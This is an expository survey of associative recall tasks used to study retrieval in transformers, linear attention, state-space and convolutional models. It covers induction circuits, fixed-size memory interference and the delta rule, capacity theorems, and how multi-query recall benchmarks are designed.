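# Associative recall tasks as tests of retrieval mechanisms in sequence and geometric models

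## What an associative recall task is and what it is used to find out

An associative recall task presents a neural network with a list of key-value pairs, repeats one of the keys, and tests whether the network returns the value paired with that key. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct continuation is 3. The letters A, C, F and D are the task keys, the digits 2, 3, 9 and 1 are the task values, and the final C is the query. The task is also called associative retrieval, associative memory and induction, among other names.

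The pairs are new in every sequence. C goes with 3 here but may go with 7 in the next example, so over the whole training set C predicts every digit equally well. A network that relied only on what it had learned about C in training would be right about one time in ten, and one that guessed among the four digits in the input would be right one time in four. To do better, a network must use the pairing in the input. Arora, Rathi and colleagues tested this by training models on sequences of 32 pairs and then corrupting the one key that mattered. The probability that a transformer gave to the right answer fell from 100 percent to about 5 percent, close to the 3 percent expected from a random guess among 32 values. In a companion task, they drew the pairs from a grammar that made some pairings more likely than others. There, the probability of the right answer stayed well above zero after the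 same corruption, because the models had partly memorised the grammar.

Since the answer is available only in the input, some part of the network has to carry it from its position there to the position where the network must produce it. Researchers use the task to find out whether a network contains an identifiable mechanism for this, and in which components. Predicting ordinary text can require the same kind of retrieval. If the name "Tim Rice" has appeared once and "Tim" appears again, a model can often predict the surname only by retrieving it from the earlier text.

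### The models under comparison

A language model turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or, here, a single symbol) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compares models in which each layer has a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The models in the recall literature differ mainly in the sequence mixer.

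Each layer adds its output to the vector already present at a position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that in a model built only from attention layers, the residual stream is exactly a linear combination of the token vectors and the outputs of the attention heads. A researcher can therefore split the model's output into contributions from individual heads. A model with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one, and the final C alone contains no information about the 3.

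**Attention** is the sequence mixer of the transformer. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head computes three vectors, called here the attention query, attention key and attention value to distinguish them from the queries, keys and values of the recall task. To produce its output at the last position, a head takes the dot product of the last token's attention query with the attention key of each token so far, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then writes the weighted sum of the attention values into the residual stream. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the output at position i is the sum, over all positions j up to i, of a(i,j) · x(j) · W, where a(i,j) is the attention weight, x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and the matrix W determines what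 the head copies from there.

Task keys and values are different from attention keys and values. In the running example, the digit 3 is only a task value, but every head computes an attention query, key and value for it, as it does for every other token. A head that compares the final C with every earlier token and finds the identical one has located only the task key. The answer is the next token to the right, so matching the two C's is not enough to retrieve it.

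Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a sequence roughly quadruples the computation. Researchers developed alternatives to attention to avoid this growth.

**Linear attention** drops the step that turns scores into weights summing to one, or replaces it with something simpler. The layer can then store the contributions of all past tokens in one matrix of fixed size, so it doesn't need a list of those tokens. At each token, the layer updates the matrix by adding the product of an attention value and an attention key. It reads from the matrix by multiplying it by the current attention query.

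**State-space models** also carry such a summary forward. In their survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024) distinguish stateless models, which process the whole sequence at once, from recurrent ones, which process one element at a time and keep a state that combines each new input with earlier ones. In the simplest linear case, the update is s(t+1) = M·s(t) + N·u(t) and the output is R·s(t), where s is the state, u is the input, and M, N and R are matrices learned in training. Mamba, the state-space model that appears most often in recall experiments, makes parts of this update depend on the input. Recall is difficult for both linear attention and state-space models because their recurrent state has a fixed size but must hold all the pairs before the query reveals which one matters. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues prove that the state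 a recurrent model needs grows with the number of pairs it must recall.

**Hyena** uses long convolutions, which are filters as long as the whole sequence, and has no attention or, in its usual form, state. A convolution computes the output at position i as a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on how far back the input is. Training fixes these weights, so they are the same for every sequence. In the running example, the answer, 3, is five places before the query. If the query were A, the answer would be seven places back, and if it were F, three. A fixed filter cannot single out the right distance, because that distance changes with the input. Hyena compensates with gating, which multiplies vectors element by element so that the content of the tokens has some influence on what passes through.

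A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common way to draw a circuit as a graph, with heads and neurons as nodes and connections through the residual stream as edges. Elhage and colleagues also call each half of a single head a circuit. The "QK circuit" determines which positions the head reads from, and the "OV circuit" determines what it moves from there. The two are separable, so a researcher can study each independently.

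### From associative memories to induction heads

The idea of association is much older than the task. Between 1967 and 1972, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins worked in Edinburgh on memory devices that spread each stored item over many elements instead of giving it an address. Willshaw later wrote that they were particularly interested in designs that neural tissue could implement. Their best-known paper, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram, then a popular model of such a memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of simple units that recovers an entire stored pattern from any sufficiently large part of it. Both lines of work aimed to build an associative memory. The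 later recall task instead measures whether training has given an associative memory to a network designed for another purpose, such as predicting text.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka, 2014) gave the task something close to its present form. A neural Turing machine is a network that learns to write to and read from a separate memory matrix. In the task, it received a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then received one of the items again and had to output the next one in the list. Any item but the last could be the task key, and the item after it was the task value. The machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million. One version of the machine was also nearly perfect on lists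 of 12 items, twice the length of the longest lists in training.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, brought the task down to letters and digits. Their input "c9k8j3f1??c" has the answer 9, and apart from the question marks it is the running example. They added to a recurrent network a second set of weights that changes while the network processes a sequence. After each step the fast-weight matrix W becomes

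W(t) = λ·W(t−1) + η·h(t)h(t)ᵀ,

where h(t) is the vector of hidden activities, λ makes old entries fade and η sets the strength of new ones. Multiplying this matrix by the current hidden vector h gives a sum over all past hidden vectors, each weighted by its dot product with h and by its age. Ba and colleagues pointed out that this is a form of attention to the past. It is also close to what linear attention does with its recurrent state, and the idea is still in use: *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a layer that writes key-value associations from the input into its memory matrices as it goes along.

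The error rates depended heavily on the number of recurrent units:

| Model | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| LSTM with added associative memory | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

A network with H hidden units can keep only about H numbers in its activities, while a fast-weight matrix has H² entries, which is consistent with the large gap at 20 units. The gap nearly disappears at 100 units. Tests of only the larger networks would therefore have suggested that the four designs are equally good at recall, and would not have shown that one of them stores the pairs in a fast-weight matrix instead of in its activities.

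Interest in associative recall revived when researchers began to study the inner workings of transformers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which is what the running example requires. They tested these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, which they considered probably the hardest test available because the ordinary statistics of language don't help there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made random sequences part of the definition, because on natural text a head that merely attends to plausible next words could be mistaken for an induction head. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text.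 If that is right, a toy task with letters and digits measures something that matters for large language models. Designers of new architectures adopted the task as a test that takes little compute, and researchers have since adapted it to 3D vectors and graphs.

### Behavioural tests, mechanistic tests and probes

Associative recall tasks are used for both behavioural and mechanistic tests. A behavioural test establishes whether the model gets the answer, measured by accuracy or by the probability the model assigns to the correct value. Mechanistic tests establish which components produce the answer and what each contributes. They belong to the field of mechanistic interpretability, which Olsson and colleagues define by its aim of systematically characterising a network's internal circuitry. In practice, researchers inspect attention patterns and weights, disable components, or replace an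 internal activation and observe what happens to the output.

A model's accuracy on the task does not show how it computes the answer. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models that both answered more than 90 percent of queries correctly, but when they intervened on the activations, they found that the two architectures join task key and task value at different positions in the sequence. A low score does not show which step of the computation is missing. Accuracy still matters, because a claim about the circuit behind a skill means little if the model barely has the skill, and Arora, Rathi and colleagues say that a mechanistic evaluation still needs it.

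Papers often place the recall task under mechanistic interpretability when they have carried out only the behavioural test. *Zoology*, by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, discusses the task in an appendix section whose title begins with "Mechanistic Interpretability" and says that work in that field inspired it. Its own evidence, however, consists of accuracy on synthetic sequences, prediction error on real text, and proofs about how large a model of a given type must be to solve the task. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues also added attention to a few layers of a convolutional model, which removed most of the deficit. That is good evidence about what the architecture lacks, but they judged the change by the model's output, and it does not identify the components that perform recall in any trained network.

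According to Arora, Rathi and colleagues, earlier work with synthetic recall tasks measured performance solely by behavioural metrics. This is a fair description of the comparisons between architectures, but somewhat too sweeping for the 2014 paper *Neural Turing Machines*. In it, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka plotted what their machine wrote to memory and where it read, and inferred an algorithm from the plots. At the marker that separates two items, the machine stores a compressed summary of the item just past. When the query arrives, it computes the same summary again, finds the matching location, and moves one place on to read the next item. This is a mechanistic account, though the paper doesn't call it one, and it rests on observation alone. *Neural Turing Machines* reports no experiment that altered the stored summary to see whether the answer changed.

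A probing classifier is a separate small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations of the network under study. In the running example, the researcher could collect the residual stream at the position of each task value over thousands of sequences and train a classifier to predict the task key that came just before. If the classifier succeeds at the position of the 3, the activation there contains information about C in a form the classifier can extract. This is not a behavioural result, because it does not depend on the network's answer, and it does not establish a mechanism, because the network may never use that information. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher has to change the activation. If the network still answers 3 after the researcher replaces that activation with one from a different sequence, then either the network never used that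 record of the pair or it has another one elsewhere.

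## The mechanisms a model could use to recall a pair

To answer 3 in the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a network must join the earlier C to the 3 that follows it (the association step), then use the final C to fetch that 3 (the retrieval step). The candidate mechanisms differ in which component performs each step and in which layer. They therefore leave information about the key in different places after the first layer, and a researcher can look for it there. The tokens are numbered from 1, so the earlier C is at position 3, the answer at position 4 and the query at position 9.

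### The two-layer induction circuit

The circuit that Elhage and colleagues described uses one attention head in each of two layers. The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 4 then contains both its own token, 3, and the token before it, C. Position 6 likewise contains 9 and F. The second-layer head, called the induction head, builds its attention query at position 9 from the current token, C, and compares it with each position's attention key, which is built from the preceding token. Position 4 matches, so the head copies that position's own token, 3, to the output.

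An attention head has two halves, the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and one matrix describes each. In the QK circuit, the attention score between position i and an earlier position j is x(i)ᵀ·W_QK·x(j), where x is the residual stream. In the OV circuit, the head moves W_OV·x(j) from j to i.

In the first layer, x(j) contains only the token at position j and perhaps its position. A first-layer head can therefore score the digits 2, 3, 9 and 1 by their identity and position, but not by the letter before each one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model is equivalent to a table of which token follows which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. In the running example, such a head can attend from the final C to the digits and copy them, but this raises the probability of all four, so the model has only a one-in-four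 chance of guessing correctly. The same limitation appears in ordinary text, where a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

The previous-token head removes this limit. Write e(j) for the embedding of the token at position j and P for the W_OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, and leaving out the other heads,

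x(j) = e(j) + P·e(j−1).

The second-layer score between the query and position j now includes the term e(9)ᵀ·W_QK·P·e(j−1). If the combined matrix W_QK·P gives high scores to identical tokens, this term is large wherever the token before j is a C. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of an earlier head feeds the attention keys of a later one. The induction head's W_OV must also copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's probability. A researcher can check both requirements from the weights alone, and the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model met both.

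Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced a state-space layer named H3, sketch explicit settings for a two-layer attention model that solves the task:

1. In the first layer, the attention query at position i is the positional vector of position i−1, and the attention key at each position is its own positional vector. The score peaks at the previous position, so the attention weights approximate a shift of the whole sequence by one.
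2. The attention value is the token's encoding, confined to the first half of the vector. A skip connection puts the current token in the second half. Position 4 now contains the pair (C, 3).
3. In the second layer, the attention query extracts the current token, the attention key extracts the previous token, and the attention value extracts the current token.
4. At position 9 the attention query is C. It matches the attention key at position 4, and the head returns 3.

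The sketch assumes that the positional vectors are distinct enough for the softmax, which turns scores into weights summing to one, to single out the previous position. The token vectors must likewise be distinct enough for the softmax in the second layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without feed-forward networks, and that the first layer doesn't need to compare content and the second doesn't need relative position. If the first layer doesn't compare content, replacing the letters and digits with others should leave its head's attention pattern unchanged.

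Some tasks require matching more than one token, for instance when a key spans several tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to induction heads that match the last k tokens, for any k. An earlier construction used three layers.

Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a second algorithm exists for models whose residual stream contains positional vectors. The forum explainer *Induction heads—illustrated* calls it Q-composition. At the query, position 9, the first head finds the earlier C and copies its position, 3. A later head then attends to position 4. The algorithm never stores C there. In models that add positional information only to attention queries and keys, a head has no position to copy, so the algorithm is impossible unless the model can work out positions from other information. The explainer's author knew of no evidence that any model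 does this to build an induction head.

### Short convolutions

A short convolution can perform the association step in place of a previous-token head. It replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and the few just before it, using weights fixed in training. With a window of two tokens, its output at position 4 is a mixture of 3 and C, the same information the head supplies. The fixed weights that make recall hard for a long convolution are not a problem here, because the distance from a task key to its value is always one.

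Attention or a recurrent state can then perform the retrieval. Arora, Rathi and colleagues compare two models that differ in where they put the convolution. Based, a hybrid, alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, so the joined pair sits at position 4 between the layers, as it does in the induction circuit. Mamba applies a short convolution inside every layer, just before the state-space update, so it can join and retrieve within one layer. In their experiments, neither model learned the task without the short convolution. *Muir*, a study of linear attention (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026), describes this kind of local mixing before the state update as standard practice and critical for recall.

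Fu and colleagues also show, with explicit weights, how a single H3 layer could perform both steps. The layer computes three signals Q, K and V from its input, as attention does, and combines them as

Q ⊙ diag(shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The shift component is a small state-space model that outputs the previous token's signal. The diagonal component is a state-space model that, with these weights, keeps a running sum.

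Their example has four keys and four values, like the running example. Each letter has its own head, and each digit has a two-bit code that goes to all the heads. In the head for C, the shifted signal is nonzero only right after a C. It lets the code of 3 through at position 4 and multiplies the incoming code by zero everywhere else, so the running sum equals the code of 3 from position 4 onward. At position 9, the signal Q is nonzero only in the head for C, so that head outputs the code of 3 and the other three output zero.

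This design needs one head for every possible key. That is practical with a vocabulary of ten tokens, and Fu and colleagues' trained H3 models answered 99.8 percent of queries correctly at that size. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and 32 pairs, the H3 models that Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained gave the right answer a probability below 2 percent. One would expect such a drop from this design, though the two experiments also differed in sequence length and training data.

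### Direct retrieval

Arora, Rathi and colleagues use "direct retrieval" for a one-layer solution that writes the association straight to the query position. After the layer runs, position 9 contains the answer, and position 4 contains nothing about C that the answer depends on. Because the definition covers only what is found between layers, it includes Mamba and the hand-built H3 layer, even though each joins the key to the value inside the layer with a short convolution or a shift. Telling these cases apart requires measurements inside the layer.

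| Mechanism | Position 4 after the first layer | Position 9 after the first layer | Left for the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | 3, and "preceded by C" | C, without the answer | Match C and copy 3 |
| Q-composition | 3 only | C, and the position of the earlier C | Attend one place further on and copy 3 |
| Short convolution in a layer of its own | A mixture of 3 and C | C, without the answer | Match C and return 3, by attention or recurrent state |
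| Direct retrieval in the first layer | Nothing about C that the answer needs | The answer, 3 | Nothing |

Direct retrieval can also happen in the second layer. In that case, the only useful record of the earlier C after the first layer is at its own position, position 3.

Q-composition and direct retrieval both put the decisive information at position 9 after the first layer, so a test that only identifies which position matters could not distinguish them. A researcher would also have to find out whether position 9 contains an address or the digit itself, for instance by changing the digit at position 4 after the first layer and checking whether the answer changes to match.

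### How a fixed-size memory stores pairs

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, derive the fixed-size matrix of linear attention from ordinary attention. Without the softmax, the output for an attention query q is the sum over past positions of v(j)·(k(j)·q), where k(j) and v(j) are attention keys and values. The same sum equals S·q, with

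S = Σ v(j)·k(j)ᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, a matrix formed from one value vector and one key vector. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that Teuvo Kohonen described the same kind of memory in 1972. The matrix helps with recall only if k comes from the task key and v from the task value. At position 4, a layer that receives only the 3 would store it under a key computed from the 3 itself, so an association step has to come first.

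Suppose the memory holds two pairs. The first has key (1, 0) and value (1, 0), and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 1). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The sum of the two outer products is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading it with the key (1, 0) gives (1, 0.6), but the correct value is (1, 0). The extra 0.6 is interference from the second value, which is added to the answer in proportion to the dot product of the two keys.

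There is no interference if the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. But a d-dimensional space has at most d orthogonal directions, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a memory with d-dimensional keys starts to make retrieval errors once it stores more than d associations. These errors may not produce a wrong answer at first. In the example, the correct entry, 1, is still larger than the leaked 0.6, so a decoder that picks the largest entry would answer correctly. Each additional overlapping pair would add another leak.

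Schlag and colleagues proposed a different way to write. Before storing a new pair, the model reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, and then it writes only the difference:

S(new) = S + β·(v − S·k)·kᵀ.

This is the delta rule, and β is the write strength, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. In the example, before the second write, the memory returns (0.6, 0) for the second key. With β = 1, the model adds the outer product of (−0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which gives a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). The memory now returns exactly (0, 1) for the second key, but it returns (0.64, 0.6) for the first.

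| Method | Read with (1, 0), correct value (1, 0) | Read with (0.6, 0.8), correct value (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive writing | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule, second write at β = 1 | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, second write at β = 0.5 | (0.82, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Softmax attention, inverse temperature 10 | (0.982, 0.018) | (0.018, 0.982) |

When keys overlap, the delta rule at full strength favours the newest pair at the expense of the older one. The gap between the right and wrong entries for the first key shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. Any pair may be tested in a recall task, so the rule can hurt as well as help. It has a clear advantage when a key is repeated. If C is paired with 3 and later with 7, additive writing stores the sum of both values under C, while the delta rule at full strength replaces the 3 with the 7. If the same pair appears twice, additive writing doubles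 the stored value and the delta rule leaves it unchanged. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), which is about training such models efficiently, cites earlier work for the view that the delta rule uses a fixed-size state better than additive writing does.

Softmax attention avoids most of the problem by storing every pair separately and amplifying the differences between the keys' scores. For the query (1, 0), the two keys score 1 and 0.6. Multiplying by an inverse temperature of 10 makes the scores differ by 4, so the softmax puts 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982, of its weight on the right pair. However, the model must store a list of keys and values that grows with the sequence.

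Recent models add learned gates to the delta rule. Gangavarapu and colleagues start from a version in which separate gates set how quickly each row of the state fades, how much of the old prediction the update erases, and how much of the new value it writes. They found that slowly fading rows build up much larger entries than the others and dominate what the model reads out. The model then compensates by erasing more, which removes stored associations too early. To correct this, they re-weight the rows at readout. With fixed row weights, accuracy stayed near 100 percent up to a million tokens on passkey retrieval, where a model has to return a code planted in a long text. The earlier model failed beyond 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Because a passkey is a single item, this result is more about how long a memory lasts than how many pairs it can separate.

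### What the theorems rule out

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on every recurrent model, however it writes to its state. The task is to copy a whole string of L tokens, drawn uniformly from an alphabet of D. Once the model has read the string, its output depends on the string only through the state. A model with |S| possible states can therefore produce at most |S| different copies, while there are Dᴸ possible strings. Its error rate must exceed 1 − |S|/Dᴸ, so a model whose state has fewer than L·log₂(D) − 1 bits fails more than half the time. The limit holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per step.

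The same counting applies to recall because the query comes last. In the running example, even if the letters and their order never changed, the state would have to distinguish 10⁴ lists of digits for the model to answer correctly every time, which takes about 13.3 bits.

The states of real models often hold more bits than this bound requires. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could encode at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound therefore rules out recall only for long inputs, and when a recurrent model fails on 32 pairs, the cause is usually something else, possibly interference. The two-by-two matrix in the example above holds 128 bits at 32-bit precision, enough for eight tokens from that vocabulary, but a linear readout can fully separate only two keys.

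Jelassi and colleagues also show that a two-layer transformer can copy the same random strings with a width that grows only logarithmically with their length. It matches the last n tokens against earlier text and copies the token that came next, which is the induction circuit with a longer match. Its stored keys and values still take memory proportional to the string's length, which is the least any model can use for copying, up to logarithmic factors.

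A second theorem concerns the depth needed for the induction heads task, which is to return whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, show that a one-layer transformer needs h·m·p to grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. Two layers are enough with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and about log n bits, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols. Theoretical papers often use "induction head" to refer to the task, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, likewise defines an induction head as a function on sequences. Elsewhere in the recall literature, the term means a component of a trained network.

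The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has k random bits, and Bob has a number i. Alice may send one message, after which Bob must name her i-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know i, she has to send at least k bits. Together they build an input of k pairs followed by a question mark, with Alice's bits as the values. Bob's keys are all 0 except for a question mark in the i-th pair, so the correct answer at the end is Alice's i-th bit.

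An attention head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums, each with one term per position. Each term depends only on the final token and the token at that position, so Alice can add up the terms for her values and Bob can add up the rest. Alice sends her subtotals, which take on the order of m·p bits per head, and Bob computes the answer. If the transformer is always right, the message must carry k bits, so h·m·p cannot be much smaller than k.

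The argument depends on each attention key and value reflecting a single token. If a short convolution has already mixed Bob's key into the position of Alice's value, the sums no longer separate, and the theorem does not apply. One layer of attention with a short convolution in front is therefore a realistic design for recall. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it may not limit the models used in small experiments. A layer with 4 heads, an embedding dimension of 64 and 16-bit numbers has h·m·p = 4,096, far above the 32 bits in 32 binary values, so the theorem would not explain a one-layer transformer of that size failing on 32 such pairs.

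*State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) shows that a single convolutional state-space layer with fixed filters can imitate attention if feed-forward networks are placed before and after it. Together they return, to any desired accuracy, the value whose key has the largest dot product with the query, as long as that key leads by some margin. Two such layers solve associative recall for every input in which the keys are distinct and keys and values come from separate vocabularies. The number of parameters grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size W, compared with an earlier bound of √W·log²W for Hyena-type models without the feed-forward networks.

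This does not contradict Jelassi and colleagues, whose bound concerns input-dependent memory and leaves parameters unrestricted. For V pairs, Nishikawa and Suzuki's filters span 2V tokens, and their network definition limits the size and number of weights but not the precision of activations. Their bound also improves on the older one only for very large vocabularies. It limits the width, depth and number of nonzero weights to order log¹³W. For W = 8,192, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, this is about 2.6 trillion, compared with roughly 7,300 for the older bound. The theorem shows that fixed filters do not prevent recall in principle, but it gives no reason to expect a small trained model to find the solution.

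### Linear and exponential capacity

*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares the capacity of several memories and adds a new one. In the new memory, each head projects a token to a short code of d numbers, whose signs form a binary address. For example, the code (+0.9, −0.4, +0.7) gives the address 101, which selects cell 5 of eight. The head adds the token's value to that cell, and a query whose code has the same signs reads from it. The computation needed for a read doesn't depend on how much text came before.

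A head with d-bit addresses has 2ᵈ cells, whereas a linear-attention head with keys of width d can separate only about d pairs. The models that Dennis and colleagues trained have 22 heads and d = 12, which gives 90,112 cells, compared with about 264 pairs for linear attention. But if two keys share an address, a read returns the average of their values, so the projection has to learn to give them different addresses. The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example have no negative entries, so if they were used directly as codes, they would share a cell and a read would return (0.5, 0.5).

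Signs give no gradient to learn from, so during training Dennis and colleagues replace the lookup with a weighted sum over past positions. The weight between a query code q and a key code k is

Π (1 + tanh(qᵢ)·tanh(kᵢ))/2,

with one factor for each of the d bits. This is the probability that all bits agree if each code entry sets the odds of its bit. As the entries grow, the weight approaches 1 for matching signs and 0 otherwise, and the trained model can switch to the plain lookup. An extra penalty pushes the codes toward definite signs, but only after the model has largely learned the task, because a code that settles too early settles on an arbitrary cell and can no longer move.

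They trained one-layer models on lists of 8 to 512 pairs, followed by 64 distractor tokens and then the queries. Chance was 0.002.

| Pairs | Softmax attention | Direct access | Linear attention | Selective state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | chance |
| 128 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | chance |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | chance |
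| 512 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.340 | chance |

Linear attention began to fail near its theoretical limit of 264 writes. It writes at every token, including the distractors, so 64 pairs produce 208 writes and 128 pairs produce 336. The state-space model, which follows Mamba's design, failed much earlier even though its state was the same size (8,448 numbers). Tripling that state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 0.613, but accuracy stayed at chance from 128 pairs on, so state size cannot be the whole explanation. Dennis and colleagues suggest that this kind of recurrence lacks an explicit operation for binding a key to a value. However, they used a single learning rate for all models, so poor training may also explain the failure.

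Direct access needed 1,694 arithmetic operations per generated token in its attention layer, compared with more than two million for softmax attention at 512 pairs. But it needs a lot of storage. Each head has a table of 4,096 cells with 32 numbers each, or about 2.9 million numbers over 22 heads, which is 341 times the state of the linear-attention model. The exponential capacity requires an exponentially large memory, as would any model that filled that capacity, according to the bound of Jelassi and colleagues. The experiment used little of this capacity. At 128 pairs, the trained model wrote to only 59 of the 4,096 cells in each head, and models with addresses of 6, 8 or 10 bits did just as well.

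Dennis and colleagues performed the association step for all five mechanisms by giving each position the embeddings of the last two tokens side by side. Position 4 in the running example would therefore have started with both C and 3. They did this because the theorem by Sanford and colleagues implies that one-layer models would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. Their accuracies measure how many joined pairs each memory can keep apart, but not whether a model can learn to join them.

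## Designing a token task that only retrieval can solve

Dennis and colleagues gave their models keys and values already joined, so their task tested only retrieval. Designing the data generator, the program that writes the sequences, involves many such choices. Some set how much a model has to remember or over what distance, and others determine whether it can score well without retrieval.

### Multi-query associative recall

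Much recent work uses multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in *Zoology*. The older version of the task had fewer than 50 symbols and one query per sequence, always in the same position. H3 and Hyena solved it perfectly at most lengths but lagged behind attention on ordinary text, mainly where a phrase recurred. *Zoology* concluded that the older task left out what makes recall hard in text, which often requires several retrievals in one pass, at varying positions, from a vocabulary much larger than the model dimension. When there are only a few symbols, a model can reserve a head for each key, as the hand-built H3 layer does, and a single query means it has to cover only one distance per sequence.

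Formally, the input is a sequence x(0), …, x(N−1) of tokens from a vocabulary C. For every position i from 1 to N−1, if there is an earlier position j with x(j) = x(i), the correct output at i is x(j+1). For example, if the table is "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and the queries are A, C, F, E and B, the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

This definition doesn't specify which value is correct if a key occurs several times with different values, or what to output for a key that never occurred. *Cartridges* (2025), a study of compact representations for long contexts, defines the correct output as the value from the key's last occurrence, or the zero vector if the key is absent.

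For each sequence, the *Zoology* generator uses half the vocabulary as keys and the other half as values, pairs them at random, and writes D pairs into the first 2D positions. It then places each of these keys a second time, at a distance drawn from a power-law distribution, because the gaps between repeated phrases in text also follow a power law.

### Pairs, length and spacing

The number of pairs determines how much a model must store, while the sequence length and the placement of the queries determine how many distances it must cover. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues varied the two separately. They lengthened the sequences from 64 to 512 tokens while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Attention models with a dimension of 64 solved the task at every length, but the gated-convolution models exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their dimension was at least the sequence length.

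They then fixed the length at 256 and raised the number of pairs from 8 to 64. With more pairs, a recurrent state has more to store, and attention with a limited reach can miss some of them. Attention restricted to a window of 32 tokens did well up to 16 pairs, which fill 32 tokens, and fell behind full attention beyond that.

Other studies change the sequence length and the number of pairs together. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) uses 4 pairs in 64 tokens, 8 in 128, 16 in 256 and 64 in 512. The last step doubles the length but quadruples the number of pairs, so a drop in accuracy there could come from either change. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) sets the length to six times the number of pairs. Accuracy in these studies usually means the share of queries answered correctly. A score of 50 percent with 4 pairs means the model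 recalls two of the four values on average, but it doesn't measure how often the model gets a whole sequence right.

The distance between a key and its query can matter as much as the number of pairs. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) reports that the usual generator tends to query a key soon after it first appears. That study placed the queries uniformly instead, and Mamba failed with only 8 pairs, although earlier studies had reported good results for it. The paper attributes the failure to the placement, which is plausible because short gaps favour a model whose memory fades.

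### Symbols, filler and hidden answers

If keys and values come from separate halves of the vocabulary, a model can tell them apart by token identity. Dennis and colleagues instead drew both from the same 512 symbols, which makes the task harder. If "quartz" is the value of one pair and the key of another, two different tokens follow a "quartz" in the table. An induction head that checks only the preceding token would match both, so the model also has to identify where each pair begins.

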